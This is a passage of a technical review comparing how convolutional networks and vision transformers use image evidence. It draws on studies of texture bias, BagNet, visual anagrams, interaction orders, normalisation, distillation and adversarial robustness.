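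### Texture, local shape and the arrangement of parts

Two networks that depend on the same region may still use different properties of it. A network could recognise the indigo bird by its colour or by its texture, the fine pattern of its feathers. It could also use local shape, such as the outline of the beak, or the arrangement of parts, with the head and tail at opposite ends of the body.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that can't use the arrangement of distant parts. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so its receptive field is limited to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A linear classifier calculates how strongly each small window supports each class, and BagNet averages these values over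 the image. It works like the imaginary network that adds up head, wing and tail.

BagNet's five best guesses included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet images with 33-pixel windows, each about 2% of the picture, and for 80.5% with 17-pixel windows, which is about the level of AlexNet. Most of the evidence lay on the object itself, such as an animal's eyes or legs, but some was incidental. BagNet often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up.

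BagNet shows that a network can classify most ImageNet images correctly by adding up local evidence, without relating distant parts of the image to each other. A high ImageNet score therefore doesn't show that a network relates distant parts. But BagNet doesn't show that ordinary networks work the way it does. Its best version gets 61% of images right on the first guess, compared with 76% for the older ResNet-50, and some of that gap could come from ResNet-50 using larger parts of the image or how the parts are arranged.

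Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary convolutional networks resemble BagNet. They replaced spaced-out patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If $\ell(x)$ is the class output for picture $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to patch $i$, an adding network satisfies

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr)$$

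provided the patches are far enough apart. They measured the correlation between the two sides. It was high for VGG-16 when patches were more than 30 pixels apart, and lower for deeper and more accurate networks. They conclude that distant parts interact little in VGG-16. A correlation can miss interactions, however. If hiding all the patches always cost exactly half of the sum of the separate losses, the correlation would be perfect even though the patches were highly redundant.

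The study also used BagNet's heat maps to choose which patches to hide from VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. Hiding these patches reduced confidence more than hiding patches chosen by several common methods, even though those methods had access to the tested networks. These networks therefore also rely on regions with strong local evidence, even where they combine that evidence differently from BagNet. The study predates vision transformers, so it didn't test any.

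### Removing one cue at a time

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made hybrid pictures, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, and found that the networks tended to name the texture and people the shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. The added textures contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A forced choice between two cues shows which one prevails, but not how well a network would perform if one of them were removed.

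Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from about 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept, with results from 20 human participants for comparison.

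| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |

Modern training raised ResNet-50's result on the 6×6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, closing about three quarters of the gap with DeiT or Swin. ViT's result was close to that of the retrained ResNet-50. Training also mattered among transformers, and a ViT trained to match pictures with captions (CLIP) reached 76%. Some convolutional networks, such as EfficientNet and ConvMixer, still did badly, so architecture may matter too.

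The remaining gap between the families is hard to attribute to attention, because the transformers have more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. The scoring rule also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the result for ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt, rose from 65% to 75%, a change about as large as the difference between ConvNeXtV2 and DeiT under the stricter rule.

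The experiment supports the claim about training better than the claim that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle was the stronger disruption, so it would be expected to reduce accuracy more. It also creates artificial edges, and some modern training methods may prepare networks for these by cutting up or covering training images.

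The 6×6 shuffle doesn't isolate the arrangement of parts either. Its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel windows lie entirely inside one piece. The shuffle would disrupt nearly all of BagNet's evidence, even though BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts.

### Pictures that differ only in arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator made both pictures together, gradually turning noise into pieces that fit both animals. The pairs cover nine kinds of animal.

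The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network recognises both pictures. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right. A classifier that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer and score zero, however well it recognised fur or ears.

| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 to 33 pixels | ImageNet labels | 1.4% to 5.5% |
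| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with text | 77.8% |

Of the 72 pairs, ResNet-50 got 12 right and the ordinary ViT-B/16 got 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The SigLIP version of ViT-B/16 got 56 right, although its ImageNet accuracy is slightly lower, at 75.0% against 76.4%. Among these networks, the kind of training therefore matters far more than the choice between convolution and attention.

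It is less clear which part of the training is responsible. SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from different and much larger collections of images. SigLIP also chose directly among descriptions of the nine animals, while Doshi and colleagues derived ResNet-50's answers from its 1,000 ImageNet classes. The anagrams look like paintings in black on grey, so networks trained on photographs may fail partly because of the style. Testing these networks on ordinary paintings of the same animals would show how much the style matters.

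Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention inside two transformers. DINOv2's score on the anagrams fell sharply when they let each token attend only to tokens within one or two steps, especially in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they blocked those nearby tokens and left the distant ones. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant tokens. Attention over the whole image lets a network relate distant parts, but training evidently determines how much it does so.

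These results are consistent with the small effect of the 3×3 shuffle on most networks. The shuffle tests whether a network needs the arrangement of the pieces to recognise the animal. Often it doesn't, because a ninth of a photograph can contain a complete head. The pieces of an anagram are deliberately ambiguous, so anagrams test whether a network can use the arrangement.

### Arrangement and interaction

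A network can need a combination of parts without being sensitive to their arrangement. For example, the imaginary network that requires the head, wing and tail might accept them anywhere in the picture. Moving the tail to where the head was would then not change its output. But the head and wing would still have an interaction of 6 when the tail is visible, at the highest order possible in a picture of just these three parts.

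A network can also be sensitive to the positions of parts without having any interactions. Suppose the adding network gives its 2 points per part only for a head at the top left, a wing in the centre and a tail at the bottom right. Swapping the head and the tail then lowers its score from 3 to −1, but it still has no interactions at any order.

Brendel and Bethge make a similar distinction. A classifier that only counts local features ignores their arrangement, but each feature contributes independently only if the classifier also adds them up linearly. In their linear version, five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

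The network that rewards parts in fixed positions could solve some anagrams, since the same dark piece could count as evidence for a wolf when it is at the top of the picture and for an elephant when it is at the side. A high Configural Shape Score therefore doesn't by itself prove that parts interact. For DINOv2, the experiment with restricted attention provides separate evidence that distant parts exchange information. Strong high-order interactions in Swin or ResNet wouldn't show that either uses the arrangement of parts, because researchers measure such interactions by hiding some patches and leaving the others in place. Measuring the interaction between two patches again after rearranging the others would show whether it depends on where the others are.

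## Which features of design and training produce the differences

The usual explanation for a difference between ResNet and a transformer starts from the reach of their layers. It has three premises:

1. Convolution combines neighbouring parts of a picture first, while attention can combine distant parts in its first layer.
2. An architecture makes some functions easier to compute than others, and training tends to find the easy ones.
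3. The functions that are easy with a short reach involve different interactions from those that are easy with a long reach.

If all three hold, the two families should rely on different interactions even when they train on the same photographs.

The first premise fits ResNet and DeiT but not Swin and ConvNeXt, because Swin's first windows and ConvNeXt's first kernels both span 28 pixels. Even for DeiT, the premise only describes what the first layer can do, since training sets the attention weights. In the experiment with visual anagrams, an ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant tokens than DINOv2 did, although both can attend to the whole image.

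Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of how the layers differ. Raghu and colleagues (2021) compared how the two families use local and global information at different depths. Park and Kim (2022) found that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal, and convolution as a high-pass filter, which picks out rapid changes. This difference seems to follow from their formulas. Attention averages values using positive weights, and equal weights turn 5, 1, 5, 1 into 3, 3, 3, 3. A convolution can have negative weights, and the weights −1, 2, −1 turn a constant signal into zeros but the alternating one into 8, −8, 8, −8. However, attention smooths between tokens, and each DeiT token can carry fine detail from inside its 16×16-pixel square. Frequency also differs from interaction order, since fog and Gaussian noise produced similar interaction profiles despite their different frequencies.

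### Theories of what convolution makes easy

Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, asked which regions of a picture a convolutional network can relate to each other in complicated ways. They proved their results for convolutional arithmetic circuits, simplified networks that combine neighbouring positions by multiplying their values, and then ran experiments on ordinary networks with ReLU as well. Their measure is the separation rank. Divide the picture into two parts, $A$ and $B$. The separation rank of a function is the smallest $R$ for which

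$$f(x_A,x_B)=\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(x_A)\,h_r(x_B)$$

In their deep network, every layer multiplies the values in each 2×2 window. The left and right halves of the picture meet only in the last layer, which adds up one product per feature, so the separation rank between the halves can't exceed the number of features in that layer. A checkerboard division splits every window in the first layer. A picture with 1,024 positions has 256 of these windows, and their ranks multiply. If each window has a rank of 2, the network has a rank of $2^{256}$ for this division. A shallow network that multiplies the whole picture together in one step has the same low limit for every division.

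These results show that pooling in small squares lets a network relate neighbours in far more complicated ways than it can relate the two halves of a picture. They concern distance and don't address the order of interactions. A high separation rank doesn't even imply an interaction. Let $h$ and $w$ again be 1 when the bird's head and wing are visible. The sum $h+w$ has a separation rank of 2, although the parts don't interact. The product $hw$ requires both parts, so they do interact, but its separation rank is only 1. The theorems also don't cover attention. If the argument about pooling carries over, it groups Swin, which merges tokens in 2×2 groups, with ResNet rather than DeiT.

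Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, comes closer to interactions. Bietti studied kernel methods, which have nothing to do with the kernel of a convolution. They learn from a similarity measure between pictures, and some of them describe very wide neural networks under certain kinds of training. Bietti built the similarity measure from convolution and pooling steps and worked out exactly which functions each version can learn. With one layer, they are sums over patches:

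$$f(x)=\sum_u g_u(x_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the small patch at position $u$, and $g_u$ can be any function of that patch within a broad class. Patches never interact. Pooling over a wider area pushes the functions $g_u$ at different positions to resemble one another, so a feather counts for about the same wherever it is. If a second layer squares its similarity measure, the functions become sums over pairs:

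$$f(x)=\sum_{u,v} g_{uv}(x_u,x_v)$$

The pooling width and the size of the second layer's patches limit how far apart $u$ and $v$ can be.

On CIFAR-10, a version much like the one-layer sum classified 80.9% of pictures correctly. Squaring at the second layer, which adds interactions between pairs of patches, raised this to 86.9%. A second layer that allows interactions among any number of patches reached 87.9%.

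This theory supports the first two premises for convolution but undermines the third. In a sum over pairs of patches, groups of three or more have no group effect. By the formula that links orders to group effects, each pair's interaction is then the same at every order, assuming that each of Bietti's patches lies inside one of the experimenter's squares. Convolution would therefore limit the distance between interacting patches but leave the order profile flat. Depth soon removes the limit on group size anyway, because each further squaring doubles the number of patches that can interact, and nine squarings allow groups of 512.

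### Sensitivity in transformers

Most of the comparable theory about transformers concerns sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would change the output. It usually treats inputs as strings of zeros and ones and averages over all strings. For the imaginary bird recognisers, 1 can stand for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, with a probability above 50% counting as a yes. The network that accepts any one region and the network that requires all three then both have an average sensitivity of 0.75, while the adding network, which switches to yes at the second region, averages 1.5. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore wouldn't show whether a network accepts alternatives or requires combinations, even though these two behaviours have opposite signs in an interaction profile.

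*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) measured sensitivity in networks with random weights and found it was lower in transformers than in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains the bias toward low sensitivity by how the error varies with the weights. A transformer can compute a very sensitive function, but on long inputs a tiny change in its weights then tends to give a much less sensitive one, so training has to find a very small region of weights.

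The theory can overstate what trained networks are unable to learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some input on which changing any single symbol doesn't affect the output. The function that returns the first symbol of a string has no such input, so transformers should be unable to learn it, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical lengths. DeiT has only 196 image tokens, so it isn't clear that results about very long inputs apply to it.

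*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) summarises work by Vasudeva and colleagues as finding that lower sensitivity correlates with better robustness and with flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. This correlation doesn't show how a robust network combines its evidence. The comparison with LSTMs doesn't help with the choice between ResNet and Swin either.

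### Short paths in ResNet

Predicting a network's behaviour from its connections can also fail within a single family of networks. A ResNet with 8 blocks has 256 paths from input to output because of its shortcut connections, and many of these paths pass through only a few blocks, so one might expect the blocks to contribute almost independently. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do ResNets Route?* by switching blocks off while leaving the shortcuts in place. They ran ResNet-18 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with every combination of its 8 blocks, and ResNet-34 on 1,000 pictures with every combination of its 16. They then calculated the group effects for blocks instead of patches.

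Groups of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of the sum of squared effects in ResNet-18, and groups of four to six for 72%. The total for each group size was largest at 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. This is partly because there are far more middle-sized groups than small or large ones. If all 255 groups in ResNet-18 had equal effects, groups of up to three would account for 36% and groups of four to six for 60%. But the average effect per group also grew with size and was largest for the group of all blocks, so short paths evidently don't make the blocks act independently.

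When Yan and colleagues multiplied the output of every block by a number below 1, smaller groups became dominant, as their theorem predicts. The predictions also changed, with ResNet-18 keeping 73% of its original ones at a multiplier of 0.8 and only 5% at 0.5.

In this study, "order" means the number of blocks in a group, and each block is a stage of computation that processes the whole picture. The result is therefore not evidence that ResNet needs five parts of a bird to recognize it. It is a reason not to infer simple interactions from simple steps, since each 3×3 convolution is local but dozens of them in sequence may combine information in complex ways.

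### Profiles before training

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies networks for molecules and other graphs, but it also reports ResNet's interaction strength on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Before any training, low- and high-order interactions were already much stronger than middle-order ones, and training changed this profile little. If the profile arose because training finds the interactions that an architecture makes easy, it should have developed during training.

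This is the control that Deng and colleagues' explanation of the U shape needed, and it counts against that explanation. A network that has learned nothing can't owe its weak middle orders to the difficulty of learning them. The response to filler and the cancellation of effects across contexts are better candidates, because both can occur with random weights. (Wu and colleagues also dispute the learning-strength theorem directly, on the ground that the gradients vary with the size of the context and with the architecture.)

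Locality probably doesn't explain the U shape, although Wu and colleagues attribute it to small kernels connecting only neighbours. In their own comparison, MLP-Mixer had a profile similar to ResNet's before training, even though it has neither small kernels nor attention and combines all the patches of a picture using fixed learned weights. They describe its profile after training as much smoother, but they also write that training made little difference to either network, and these two statements seem inconsistent. Locality also wouldn't explain ResNet's strong high orders.

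### Kernels, windows and normalisation

Changing one feature of a network at a time gives much better evidence about causes. Cheng and colleagues did this with kernel size in ResNets. With 7×7 or 11×11 kernels, a pair's effects no longer cancelled more at middle orders than at low ones, and higher-order interactions became more consistent across contexts. Kernel size can therefore alter an order profile by changing how much the effects cancel when they are averaged. However, an 11×11 kernel has about 13 times as many weights as a 3×3 kernel. Widening the layers, which also adds weights, had similar effects, so the larger kernels' longer reach may not be the cause.

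Jiang and colleagues investigated why ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have so many sub-explanations, the subsets of a sufficient set that keep at least half of the full-image confidence. They first shortened the reach of both networks by shrinking ConvNeXt's kernels from 7×7 to 3×3 and Swin's windows from 7×7 to 4×4 in the first two stages. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, or with group normalisation, which divides the features into groups and normalises each group within a single example.

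| Version | ConvNeXt-T, sub-explanations | ConvNeXt-T, accuracy | Swin-T, sub-explanations | Swin-T, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,360 | 82.1% | 7,268 | 81.2% |
| Shorter reach, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 81.3% | 4,276 | 81.1% |
| Shorter reach, group normalisation | 7,477 | 82.0% | 7,039 | 81.1% |
| Shorter reach, batch normalisation | 673 | 80.8% | 943 | 80.6% |

Shortening the reach removed about 40% of the sub-explanations in both networks. For Swin-T, that figure comes from comparing a published network with one that Jiang and colleagues trained themselves. The reduction is 33% when measured against their own three copies of the original Swin-T, which averaged 6,349 sub-explanations. Switching from layer to batch normalisation then removed 78% of the remaining sub-explanations in both networks. The drop in Swin-T is about seven times the standard deviation between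 those three copies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

Convolution and attention differ much less when the networks use the same normalisation. With layer or batch normalisation, the shortened Swin-T has about 1.4 times as many sub-explanations as the shortened ConvNeXt-T, and with group normalisation it has slightly fewer. In either network, layer normalisation gives about 4.5 times as many sub-explanations as batch normalisation. Attention made little difference in this comparison, which is the closest to a fair test of attention in the literature on sufficient sets, although the two designs still differ in other ways.

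Larger sufficient sets have more subsets, which can raise these counts, but set size does not explain the difference between layer and batch normalisation. The shortened ConvNeXt-T has 9.31 sufficient sets per image with either one, and the sets average 6.56 patches with layer normalisation and 6.50 with batch normalisation. The high counts for group normalisation may come largely from size, because its sets averaged 7.96 patches in ConvNeXt-T and 9.42 in Swin-T.

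Two other problems remain. First, layer normalisation may mainly help a network to recognise blurred patches. Jiang and colleagues tested these versions with blurred filling, and grey filling had cut the counts of the original ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T by a factor of five to seven, but ResNet-50's by only about a fifth. Second, the versions with batch normalisation may have unusually low confidence on complete pictures. In the cross-tests, they scored 1.24 (ConvNeXt-T) and 1.11 (Swin-T) on their own regions, on a scale where 1 is the confidence on complete pictures, so they were more confident on partly blurred pictures than on complete ones. Such low confidence on complete pictures would reduce their counts, because a smaller loss of log-odds would take them from 90% of it to 50%.

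### Why normalisation might matter

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few features dominate the prediction. It normalises each feature separately, so one can become far larger than the rest. Layer and group normalisation divide by a standard deviation taken across features, which limits the largest ones. As evidence, Jiang and colleagues plot the largest activations in the last block of each network, and the top features stand out much more with batch normalisation. If a prediction depends on a few features, hiding the patch that drives one of them could remove most of the network's confidence.

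The plots show that dominant features and low counts occur together. To test whether dominant features cause the low counts, researchers could cap the largest features in a network that uses batch normalisation and count the sub-explanations again. An easier check would be to examine the distilled DeiT-S, which has only 468 sub-explanations although it uses layer normalisation. If its features are as evenly balanced as those of the ordinary DeiT-S, dominance can't be the general explanation for low counts.

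Layer normalisation could also keep a network confident in a more direct way. Suppose one of 100 features has the value 40 and the other 99 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Layer normalisation turns the 40 into 9.7. If hiding a patch halves the feature to 20, the standard deviation also shrinks, and the normalised value is still 8.9. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so if that mean were zero, the normalised value would halve. Layer normalisation would also amplify the faint features of a blurred patch, which could explain why the counts depend so much on blur.

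An experiment would distinguish this explanation from the one Jiang and colleagues give by hiding patches while keeping layer normalisation's means and standard deviations fixed at their values for the complete image. If the network then loses confidence as fast as one with batch normalisation, the rescaling is responsible. If it still loses confidence gradually, the learned features are responsible.

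Normalisation had less effect on which image regions the networks relied on. In the map of cross-testing scores, all the versions of ConvNeXt stayed close together, and all the versions of Swin stayed close to the undistilled transformers. Normalisation still had some effect, as ResNet-50 scored 0.82 on regions from the shortened Swin-T with batch normalisation and 0.77 on regions from the version with layer normalisation.

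### Learning from a convolutional teacher

Distillation changes how a transformer uses evidence, even though the model keeps its attention layers. DeiT-S has 2,408 sub-explanations, while the version distilled from a convolutional teacher has 468. For PiT-S, another transformer, distillation lowers the count from 3,862 to 334. Jiang and colleagues also trained three copies of each version of DeiT-S themselves, and these averaged 3,731 sub-explanations without distillation and 432 with it.

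These drops are as large as the one from batch normalisation, but they are harder to interpret because the sufficient sets shrank too, from about 8 patches to 6 in the retrained copies of DeiT-S. Even if confidence falls evenly as patches disappear, the smaller size alone cuts the number of sub-explanations per set by 77%. Distillation clearly lets DeiT-S recognise pictures from fewer patches, but it is much less certain that distillation also makes confidence fall faster within a set of a given size.

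The teacher may not have to be convolutional, either, since learning from any teacher's outputs might have this effect. Touvron and colleagues trained students with both transformer and convolutional teachers, and counting the sub-explanations of both kinds of student would settle the question. Distillation's effect on regions is clearer. ResNet-50 scored 0.76 on the regions of the ordinary DeiT-S and 0.84 on those of the distilled one, a bigger shift than batch normalisation produced in Swin.

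### Robustness with matched training

Researchers have compared the robustness of the two families under matched training more often than they have compared interactions. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) trained ResNets with a recipe aligned to DeiT's. DeiT still did much better on corrupted photographs, photographs with altered textures, and natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. A DeiT with about 10 million weights beat a ResNet-18 with about 12 million, and DeiT-S matched or beat a ResNet-101 nearly twice its size, so neither the recipe nor the number of weights explains DeiT's advantage.

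The advantage doesn't have to come from attention, though. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trained networks of about DeiT-S's size, all with DeiT's 300-pass recipe. ResNet-50 was again less robust than DeiT-S, even with upgraded convolutions, but further design changes produced convolutional networks that beat the transformers on unusual pictures. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also found no clear winner in robustness between ConvNeXt and the leading transformers of the time. In their shuffling experiments, Burgert and colleagues (2025) found that modern training closes about three quarters of ResNet-50's gap to DeiT and Swin.

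Which architecture is more robust to adversarial images depends on the attack. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested networks trained on attacks that could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. Under attacks of this kind, ResNet-50 classified 36.7% of images correctly and DeiT-S 35.6%. Under an attack that limits the overall size of the perturbation instead, ResNet-50 classified 15.6% correctly and DeiT-S 40.1%.

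Croce and Hein then changed ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt step by step, and gave each version the same short course of adversarial training.

| Network | Accuracy, limit per pixel | Accuracy, limit on overall size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with a first layer that cuts the picture into separate blocks | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| and with GELU, a smoother function, in place of ReLU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
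| and with wider layers and a separate convolution for each feature | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| complete ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The new first layer more than doubled accuracy under the second attack. Transformers also start by dividing the image in this way, so someone comparing ResNet with DeiT could easily mistake an effect of the first layer for an effect of attention.

One of the later steps replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0% under the first attack and from 37.0% to 39.2% under the second. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that compositional networks resist attacks better, but the gains are small given that each figure, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 points in the same step.

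These robustness results show that small changes to a convolutional network can reproduce much of what looked like a benefit of attention, but none of them measures how a network combines its evidence.

### ResNet-18 and Swin-T again

Sumiyasu and colleagues compare signed interactions in Swin-T and ResNet-18, which differ in nearly all of these features. Swin-T has 28 million weights and ResNet-18 about 12 million, and Swin-T is about 10 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Besides attention, the models also differ in training recipe, first layer, normalisation and the reach of their layers.

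In the same study, AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18 on attacked images. AlexNet is older than batch normalisation, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause of the strongly negative high-order interactions. DeiT-Ti has both attention and layer normalisation but didn't show Swin-T's pattern on misclassified clean images, so those two features together aren't enough to produce it.

The six shortened networks that Jiang and colleagues trained would be a much better test. They combine two operations with three kinds of normalisation, and their accuracies are all between 80.6% and 82.0%. If the strongly negative interactions appeared in both networks with batch normalisation and in none of the other four, normalisation would be the likely cause. If they appeared in every ConvNeXt and no Swin, the case for attention would be far stronger.

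Controlled tests have examined how normalisation, the reach of kernels and windows, and distillation each affect the number of sub-explanations. For the order of interactions, only kernel size has had a comparable test, and only within ResNets. The claim that attention itself changes which orders a network relies on still rests on comparisons between whole networks.
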